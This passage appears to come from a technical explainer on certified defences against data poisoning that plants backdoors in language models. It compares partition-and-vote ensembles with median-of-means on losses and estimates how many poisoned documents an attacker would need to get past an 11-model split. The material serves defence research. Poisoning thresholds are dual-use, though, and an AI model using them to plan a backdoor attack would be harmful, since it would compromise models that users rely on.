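The certificate covers only the stability of a prediction, which may be wrong even without poisoning. It also requires more models as the number of poisoned samples grows. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, a defender needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all must make the same prediction. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them gives each about 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 26 million parameters. That is one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, and models this small would often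 predict different next words.

| | MoM on losses | One model per partition |
|---|---|---|
| What each block provides | An average loss | A trained model |
| Where the median or vote enters | Estimating or comparing models' risk | Each prediction |
| What the guarantee covers | Average risk on clean data | One input at a time, including inputs with a trigger |
| Main cost | Less accurate estimates with small blocks | K models, each trained on 1/K of the data |

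In practice, far fewer models might be enough, because one document does not create a backdoor. Suppose a defender randomly splits the documents, 260 billion tokens in total, among 11 models. Each model gets about 24 billion tokens and about 23 of the 250 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 did not create a backdoor. If the same threshold applies, an attacker would need more than 100 poisoned documents per model to backdoor six of the 11 models, or over 600 in total. The certificate for 11 unanimous models covers only five documents. The higher figure is based on experiments with particular backdoors, and a more efficient attack could lower it.
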